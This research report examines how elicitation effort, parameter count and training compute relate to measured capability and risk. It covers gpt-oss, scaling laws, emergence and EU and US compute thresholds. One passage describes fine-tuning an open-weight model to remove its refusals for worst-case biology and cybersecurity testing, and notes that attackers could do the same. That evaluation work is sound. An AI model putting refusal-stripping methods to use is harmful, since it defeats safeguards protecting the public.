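# Elicitation Effort, Model Size and Risk in AI Capability Evaluations

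## Size, capability, elicitation and risk: the terms and the question

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and with what safeguards. This report covers language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. They can also search the web or run code when connected to the right software.

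An evaluation's result depends on both the model and how hard the evaluator worked to get a good performance out of it. Researchers call that work elicitation. A model that fails a programming task when given only a bare question may pass with clearer instructions, somewhere to run its code and a few more tries. So a small model might, with thorough elicitation, do what a large model does when simply asked. This matters because people often use size as a proxy for danger, and some laws select models for scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them.

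### How much bigger is gpt-oss-120b?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download their parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and run or modify the models. The names give the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters. They are convenient to compare because they share a developer, a release date and a general training method.

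The parameter counts below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The last ratio comes from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) and concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | 5.6 |
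| Active parameters per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Training compute | no published figure | no published figure | about 9 |

The larger model is 1.4 times the size of the smaller by active parameters, 5.6 times by total parameters and 9 times by training compute. The choice of measure affects how people interpret results. The model card describes gpt-oss-20b as "surprisingly competitive" for a model 6 times smaller than its sibling, which is fair for total parameters. Its performance is much less surprising given the small difference in active parameters, but more surprising given the larger difference in training compute.

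Both gpt-oss models have fewer active than total parameters because OpenAI built them as mixture-of-experts models. A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of each layer consists of parallel blocks called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the rest are inactive for that token.

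In both gpt-oss models, the router picks four experts per layer for each token. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 128 each. Dividing the published expert parameter totals by the number of experts gives about 25 million parameters per expert in both models, so the larger model has many more experts of about the same size. Each token uses 4/128 of the 114.7 billion expert parameters in gpt-oss-120b, or 3.6 billion, and 4/32 of the 19.1 billion in gpt-oss-20b, or 2.4 billion. The remaining active parameters are in parts of the model that every token uses.

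Each of the three measures captures a different aspect of a model's size. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and therefore who can run it. For example, gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs a single 80 GB data-centre processor. Active parameters determine most of the computation needed for each token. Training compute measures how much computation went into making the model, and is the quantity researchers usually have in mind when they speak of scaling laws, the regularities that connect a model's size and training to its performance.

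For many models an outsider knows none of the three. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on finding security flaws but could list sizes only for the five open-weight ones, because the vendors of the other five do not disclose them. Outsiders can make estimates, and *Estimation* explains the method used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence range is a factor of 3 either way for entries it marks "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative", the label that fits its estimate for GPT-4. The ninefold difference between the two gpt-oss models would fit within the error on a "likely" estimate.

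### Two rules of thumb for compute

Two short formulas connect these measures. They count floating point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Inference means running a model after training. It takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, because the model multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Training includes the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how to adjust the parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that the backward pass needs two further calculations of the same size, one for the parameters themselves and one to carry the correction to earlier layers. These add 4 operations, for a total of 6. For mixture-of-experts models,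 Epoch AI counts only the active experts.

Training the larger model took about 9 times as much compute as training the smaller one. If OpenAI had trained both on 10 trillion tokens, the smaller would have taken 6 × 3.61 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the larger about 3.1 × 10^23. That is a ratio of 1.4, and it would be the same for any equal number of tokens. So if the rule holds, OpenAI must have trained the larger model on roughly six times as many tokens. The company says only that it used "trillions of tokens", so nobody outside can check this directly.

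Reported training time provides a rough check. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, which are processors Nvidia makes for AI work, and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of that peak. At 40 percent, 2.1 million hours come to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 5.13 billion active parameters gives close to 100 trillion tokens. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because OpenAI gives neither the number format nor the percentage of peak achieved, and an 8-bit format would double the figure. Still, it shows that a model with few active parameters can have had an enormous amount of training, which a parameter count doesn't reflect.

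Inference compute is easier to calculate. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b produces over 20,000 tokens of reasoning, on average, for each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model has 3.61 billion active parameters, so generating 20,000 tokens takes 2 × 3.61 billion × 20,000, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Generating the same number with gpt-oss-120b takes 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP. The smaller model can therefore generate only about 1.4 times as many tokens with the same compute, even though the larger one has 5.6 times as many total parameters.

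The inference rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, in training, attention in a model of typical proportions uses as much compute as everything else once the number of tokens in the text reaches about eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). For a width of 8,000, that is around 64,000 tokens. The rule therefore underestimates the compute used when a model works on one task for hours.

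### What a score measures

A test score depends on both the model and how it was evaluated. For a fixed test, the score can be written as a function, S(model, effort), where "effort" means everything the evaluator did: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any further training. Effort in this sense can't always be ranked from less to more, because an extra tool can distract the model and a larger computing budget can lower its score.

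The elicitation gap is then

G(model) = S(model, high effort) − S(model, default)

and it means little until the evaluator says what "high" and "default" were. Take gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, with its lowest reasoning setting and no tools as the default, and its highest setting plus a tool for running Python code as the high effort. Its scores in the model card are 37.1 and 98.7 percent, so the gap is 61.6 points. Someone who had seen only the first number would have had a poor idea of the model.

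Evaluators have four main means of closing the gap.

- Prompts: the evaluator words the request better, adds worked examples, or sets out how to approach the task.
- Scaffold: the evaluator puts software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns, so that it can act, look at the result and act again.
- Inference compute: the evaluator lets the model produce more tokens or make more attempts, which can raise what an already trained model achieves, as Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, described before today's reasoning models existed.
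- Fine-tuning: the evaluator trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and so changes the parameters themselves.

Fine-tuning, unlike the other three, changes the model. Whatever the others bring out was in some sense already available. Fine-tuning can unlock an existing ability or teach a new one, and evaluators cannot tell from a higher score which it did.

Elicitation matters partly because a model can fail a test for at least three reasons. The model may be unable to do the task with any elicitation method. It may be able to do the task but refuse because its developer trained it to turn down requests of that type. Or the evaluator may not have asked properly.

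Refusal is the best known of these, and developers sometimes remove it to see what the model can do without it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes fine-tuning the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, to produce a non-refusing version for each field, and then testing what those versions could do. This training both removed refusals and supplied expert material, which is sensible for estimating the worst case but less useful for working out why the original model failed.

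Poor prompting is harder to spot because the output doesn't reveal it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a particular conversation format and warns that using it correctly is critical to getting their best performance. One of its instructions is to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the next one. A tester who overlooks that gets a lower score and no error message. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) provides a cleaner measurement. It tested knowledge of grammar in two ways, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to text and by asking the model in a prompt. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, tested before any training to follow instructions, accuracy in the languages with the most resources was higher with the first method by 0.473 at 1 billion parameters, but by only 0.070 at 27 billion. Taken at face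 value, these gaps mean that prompting hid much more of the small model's knowledge than of the large one's. The test covered only one skill, and I would not expect the numbers to carry over to chat models. But the result does mean that asking every model the same question doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

On all of these readings, a success shows that the model can do the task under that setup, while a failure shows only that this setup did not get it to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the point to safety testing in general, noting that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate it.

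### Capability, propensity and risk

In this report, capability means what a model can do under a stated level of elicitation effort. Propensity means how readily it does something it can do, including whether it refuses. A model that can write working attack code but refuses 99 out of 100 requests for it has the capability and a low propensity.

Developers only partly control the propensity of open-weight models. OpenAI says of its own release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company could not add protections or withdraw access afterwards. A low propensity gives little protection against such attackers, so the risk they pose depends mainly on the model's capability. Propensity matters much more when a model stays on its developer's servers, or when ordinary users take the model's answers as given.

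Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world, which test scores do not measure. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, notes that calling a capability dangerous requires a threat model, an account of who would do what, with which resources, and what obstacles they would face. Practical barriers can prevent a model with a high score from causing harm. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that current systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk of biological or chemical weapons, since making them requires much that a text answer does not supply. Access also affects risk, because a model that fits on a home computer is available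 to more people, and is harder to monitor, than an equally capable model that does not.

### The two questions

The question of whether effort changes the ranking of small and large models has two meanings, which people confuse. Let L be the larger model's lead when both get the default treatment, and let G be a model's gain from high effort. A small model tested with high effort at least matches the large model's default score if G(small) ≥ L. To overtake the large model when both get high effort, it needs G(small) − G(large) > L, a much harder condition to meet. Suppose the default scores are 40 and 60. A gain of 25 points takes the small model to 65, past the large model's default, but if the large model also gains 25 points, it scores 85 and stays ahead. (A maximum score complicates the comparison, because a model that starts near it has little room to gain.) The first condition matters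 for whether someone without access to the best model can get its default performance from a lesser one, and the second for which model is more capable.

Size would predict risk only if it tracked capability under serious elicitation effort, and if capability tracked harm after accounting for propensity, access and practical barriers. Any claim that size predicts risk would also need to specify the measure of size, since the two gpt-oss models differ by a factor of 1.4, 5.6 or 9 depending on the measure.

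## What parameter count predicts about capability

People expect bigger models to be more capable largely because of scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Researchers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text, which gives a value in nats. Loss is not a score on any task, so researchers can't tell from it whether a model can debug a program.

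### What the scaling laws predict

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a new law to more than 400 models and found that most large models of the time had seen far too little text for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the disagreement to Kaplan's method, which extrapolated from the early part of training runs and so made large, briefly trained models look like the better choice. Hoffmann's team demonstrated their result with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the law now goes by its name:

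L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, and it is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

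Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one against the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the best split is to increase both with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb.

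The formula gives the following losses for three models. The second matches Meta's Llama 3 8B in size and training length, and the third matches Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2.16 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |

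The first two models have the same number of parameters but quite different losses. The last two have almost the same predicted loss, though one has nearly nine times as many parameters. So even the best-known formula relating size to loss doesn't predict loss from parameter count alone.

These figures are only an illustration, because the formula describes one training recipe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the best split depends on the whole experimental regime that researchers used to fit the law, and Meta's data and methods differed from DeepMind's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts new models less accurately the further their compute is from that of the models used to fit it.

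Even within one training recipe, parameter count doesn't fully predict loss. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that larger models generally reached lower loss, but that at about 170 million parameters, a deeper, narrower model beat a shallower, wider one by 0.06 nats per token. The deeper model thus gave the correct next token about 6 percent more probability on average.

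### Where size still predicts well

Among models of the same family and generation, the larger one usually scores higher. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three sibling models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters that choose answers to general, medical, legal and financial questions. After training on only 37 percent of its data, the largest outscored the finished 2-billion-parameter model in all four domains, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Ruiloba Portilla also found the larger of the two gpt-oss models ahead on every benchmark he compared.

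That lead is an average, though, and individual answers changed in both directions. Going from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters corrected 13,673 of the smaller model's wrong answers but introduced 10,608 new errors, a net gain of about 3,000 correct answers. Someone who tested both models on a handful of questions could easily have concluded that the smaller one was better.

Size also predicts how many facts a model has stored, and this holds across model families. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to a large set of models. The questions ask for facts a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91 percent of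 the variance in scores.

The likely reason is storage capacity. In earlier experiments, language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking one founding year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that number much.

Li also collected developers' published scores for open-weight models on four standard benchmarks to see how closely the scores on each benchmark tracked model size. The last column gives the average monthly change in score among newly released models of the same size.

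| Benchmark | Main content | R² with size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, so its figures are the least reliable. Still, on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, size clearly explains less of the variation in scores and small models improve faster. At 2 points a month, a new model would score 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size from a year earlier.

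Elicitation can therefore improve a model's reasoning more than its recall. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode that lets them reason before answering. Reasoning raised factual accuracy by only 2.3 points on average and did not improve it on the most obscure questions. If a task requires obscure facts, a small model will probably fail however carefully the evaluator words the prompt, unless a search tool supplies those facts.

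### Why size misleads across families

Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond scores and parameter counts lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 31 percent, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. In May 2025, a model with 8.2 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, scored 61 percent. That is nearly twice GPT-4's score with about 1/220 as many parameters. At least five changes in how developers build models contribute to results like this.

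Developers now train small models for much longer to save money, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' actual sizes with the sizes that the Chinchilla rule would recommend for their training compute. He found that the ratio of actual to recommended size has been multiplied by about 0.58 each year, which halves it roughly every 15 months. Part of this fall comes from mixture-of-experts models, for which he counted only active parameters. Llama 3 8B had 1,875 training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters.

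There may be a minimum size below which longer training can't make up for having fewer parameters. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that this critical size is around 30 percent of the Chinchilla optimum. Llama 3 8B is already below that, at about 10 percent. He also cites Huang and colleagues, who describe a size below which a model can't learn rare, complex tasks from any amount of data, because common tasks use up its capacity. If Huang and colleagues are right, longer training will help small models least on unusual tasks.

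Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises scores without adding parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table. A version that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger reasoning model R1 scored 62 percent at the same size. According to Epoch AI, an older distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. (Some laws don't count the teacher's compute.) But distillation doesn't always give a small model unusual ability for its size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared some compressed models with their larger originals and found that the smaller versions usually had less capability per parameter.

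Better data has a similar effect. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond in April 2024. Its phi-4, with about 15 billion, scored 57.5 percent in December. Microsoft trained phi-4 on an unusually large share of text generated by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. GPT-4o itself scored 49 percent, lower than the small model trained on its output. Microsoft also changed other things between Phi 3 Medium and phi-4, so the 24-point gain can't all be attributed to better data.

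Reasoning training shows most clearly that models of the same size can differ in capability, because it changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameter count. Developers reward the model for reaching correct answers, and it learns to work through problems at length. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 percent on the 2024 AIME after 8,000 steps of this training, which used about a fifth as much compute as training the base model. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48, and Epoch AI thinks the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But that comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which the company has not confirmed. Some of the improvement also comes from letting o1 think for longer on each question.

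For mixture-of-experts models, the comparison depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Alibaba released three Qwen3 reasoning models on the same day in April 2025. The two dense models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored 60 and 66.8 percent on GPQA Diamond. The third, with about 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion active for each token, scored 62 percent. That is well above what one would expect from a dense model with 3 billion parameters and a little below what one would expect from one with 30 billion. Li found that total parameters also predicted stored facts better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41.

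### How fast the required size falls

Xiao and colleagues tried to express all of this progress as a single rate. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where effective parameters means the size that a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. To find it, they trained small reference models of up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a formula linking size to loss. They fitted a second formula linking loss to benchmark scores, then ran both backwards from a given model's score. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

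The densing law is the finding that, across 29 open base models (those without instruction or reasoning training), the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. Li quotes a later figure of 3.5 months, a rate at which the size needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of about 11 a year. Tsinghua University, where half of the research team works, attributes the gains to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing.

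That rate is probably too fast to apply generally. Xiao and colleagues say it depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and they used five popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It clearly fails for factual recall. If the densing law held there, Li's factual scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month at fixed size, but they rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC re-ran an earlier version of this analysis in several ways in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and got the same answer each time, though they point out that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

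Prices also suggest slower progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that, among open models and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about a factor of 3 a year. This figure and the factor of 11 measure different things, since a small model that writes a very long answer may match a large one's score without saving as much money. But anyone planning around the factor of 11 may save much less in practice.

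Epoch AI measured the trend by comparing leading models with the best models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU costing under $2,500. In data up to August 2025, the models that fit matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in real use. Even so, an evaluator who finds a worrying reasoning ability in a large closed model should expect a much smaller, downloadable model to have it before long.

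### Abilities that appear suddenly

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models performed at chance up to some size and then improved rapidly, and called these abilities emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words as examples. It also describes the worry that followed, that dangerous abilities might appear without warning as developers scale up. Some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, but the dispute is about the sudden jumps.

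Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent. A researcher who counts only complete answers therefore sees almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though counting correct digits would show steady improvement.

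This argument explains some of the jumps but doesn't remove the safety worry. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not say all-or-nothing scoring is wrong. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Their argument does offer a better warning, because an evaluator who also measures success on each step can see a model approaching the point where it starts to complete whole tasks.

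*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies in which sharp jumps in performance remained even with continuous measures, so scoring can't account for all of them. It also describes evidence that loss predicts abilities better than parameter count does. On a hard task, models of any size stay at chance until their loss falls below some threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that only models with lower loss have.

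I find this the most useful result of the dispute because it explains why size thresholds don't last. If an ability appears once loss falls below 1.95, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model will reach that point after about 1.1 trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model after about 14 trillion. A parameter threshold measured on one generation of models will be wrong for the next if developers train it for longer. It is still unclear whether every remaining jump is real. When small models score at chance, it is hard to tell from the scores how close they are to gaining an ability, so some researchers try to predict abilities by fine-tuning them.

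### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models score lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. In hindsight neglect, one of the tasks that McKenzie and colleagues collected, the model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the decision was right. Suppose the bet had a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and the person won. The expected result was a loss of $89.50, so the decision was bad even though the person won. The prompt first shows worked examples in which good decisions turned out well and bad decisions turned out badly. Larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading pattern and judge the decision by its outcome.

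OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model reversed this trend on the same task. Much of the failure also came from the prompt, whose examples taught the wrong rule. An evaluator who saw only the falling scores might have concluded that larger models reason worse about risk, when the scores fell partly because larger models were better at following the pattern in those examples.

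In other cases, the smaller model's advantage has been harder to remove. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images did worse than a smaller one on some type of question. Asking both models to reason step by step reduced the smaller model's median net advantage from 8 to zero, and the larger model recovered 43.5 percent of the questions it had lost. But the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96 of the cases. Spatial reasoning across several images was among the most affected question types.

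*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in text. On 115 benchmark problems, small models averaged 66.1 percent and large models 41.5 percent. The study chose these problems because small models did better on them, so the selection explains part of the gap. The problems made up between 4 and 11 percent of each benchmark, and the thousands of reversals among the *Chinese Decision* models show that some such problems will appear in almost any comparison. Inverse scaling is a good reason to test the larger model with more than one prompt, but it is weak evidence that small models are generally more capable.

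### How far to trust outside estimates of size

Predicting capability from parameter count requires knowing the count, and outsiders don't know it for the leading closed models. Epoch AI's table of 25 such models lists a parameter count for only one, the early GPT-4, and OpenAI has never confirmed that figure.

A model's undisclosed size can be estimated from its speed and price, but Li says this leaves an uncertainty of more than a factor of 2, because outsiders don't know the hardware or how the developer runs the model. Li instead tests how many obscure facts a closed model can recall and estimates its size from that of an open model that recalls as many. For open models of known size, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86 percent of estimates fell within a factor of 3. The worst were much further off, with Nvidia's Nemotron-70B put at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama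 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

Closed models are harder still, because their parameter counts have to be estimated. The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code never let a model's score on any difficulty level fall below zero, although the paper said otherwise. This raised the scores of small models, which lose many points for wrong guesses, and so exaggerated the size that a high score implied. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they don't trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper estimates 4.7 trillion,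 with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Refusals also distort these estimates. The revised method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, though Li doesn't believe that the models shrank. The later ones decline to answer more often, and the scoring treats a refusal the same as not knowing. The estimate therefore partly measures a model's propensity to answer, and a developer could change it without changing the model's size.

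Outsiders can reasonably distinguish a model with 20 billion parameters from one with a trillion, but they can't rank the leading closed models by size. Any explanation of a difference between two of those models that relies on their parameter counts is therefore a guess.

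## Deciding which models to test, and how hard

By May 2025, developers had published at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). No evaluator can give all of them expert prompts, tools, a large computing budget and fine-tuning, so evaluators need an easier way to choose which models to test this thoroughly. Lawmakers had the same problem when they chose which developers must assess their models for serious risks. Most used training compute, though parts of European law still use parameter count.

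### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act sets duties at two levels. The lower level covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. Under Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission preferred to measure training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate. The test is only a default, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't count.

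The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this would train the model on about 17 trillion tokens, over 800 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model that size. A developer who followed Chinchilla would reach 10^23 FLOP with a model with about 29 billion parameters. The recital and the guidelines therefore agree only about small models with extremely long training.

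The higher level covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers at this level must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

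The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue at the same time that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties lapse. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors listed in Annex XIII: number of parameters, data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Annex doesn't specify weights for these factors.

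A developer who modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the developer can't find out that figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. This exempts nearly all fine-tuning, as the Commission intended, but it could also exempt some very large changes in capability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics through reasoning training that used about a fifth of its base model's compute. An outside company could do the same to a downloaded model and stay under the threshold.

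California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

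| Rule | Parameters | Training compute | Revenue or reach | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 1 billion (recital 98) | above 10^23 FLOP | not used | must do a wide range of tasks |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | not used | above 10^25 FLOP | not used | developer can argue that it is too low |
| EU: designation under Annex XIII | one factor | one factor | 10,000 business users create a presumption of high impact | benchmarks, autonomy, tools |
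| California: SB 53 | not used | above 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million for additional duties | not used |
| New York: RAISE Act | not used | above 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million | not used |

Models that reach the same compute threshold can have very different parameter counts, depending on how long developers train them. A dense model trained on Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters. One trained on the 1,875 tokens per parameter that Meta used for Llama 3 8B reaches it at about 30 billion. So a compute threshold can catch a small model trained for a long time that a parameter threshold would miss.

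### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute to decide which models to test. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. A company that cuts its training compute to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. The firms that rent out the processors can also check a developer's compute figures without seeing its trade secrets.

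Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they accept that some models below any threshold could be dangerous.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role thresholds can play. They have a point, since a filter doesn't have to rank models correctly if a proper test follows. But a model that the filter misses may never get the test. By the rough estimate given earlier, gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for the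 EU's presumption, but OpenAI still thought its worst-case abilities were worth testing.

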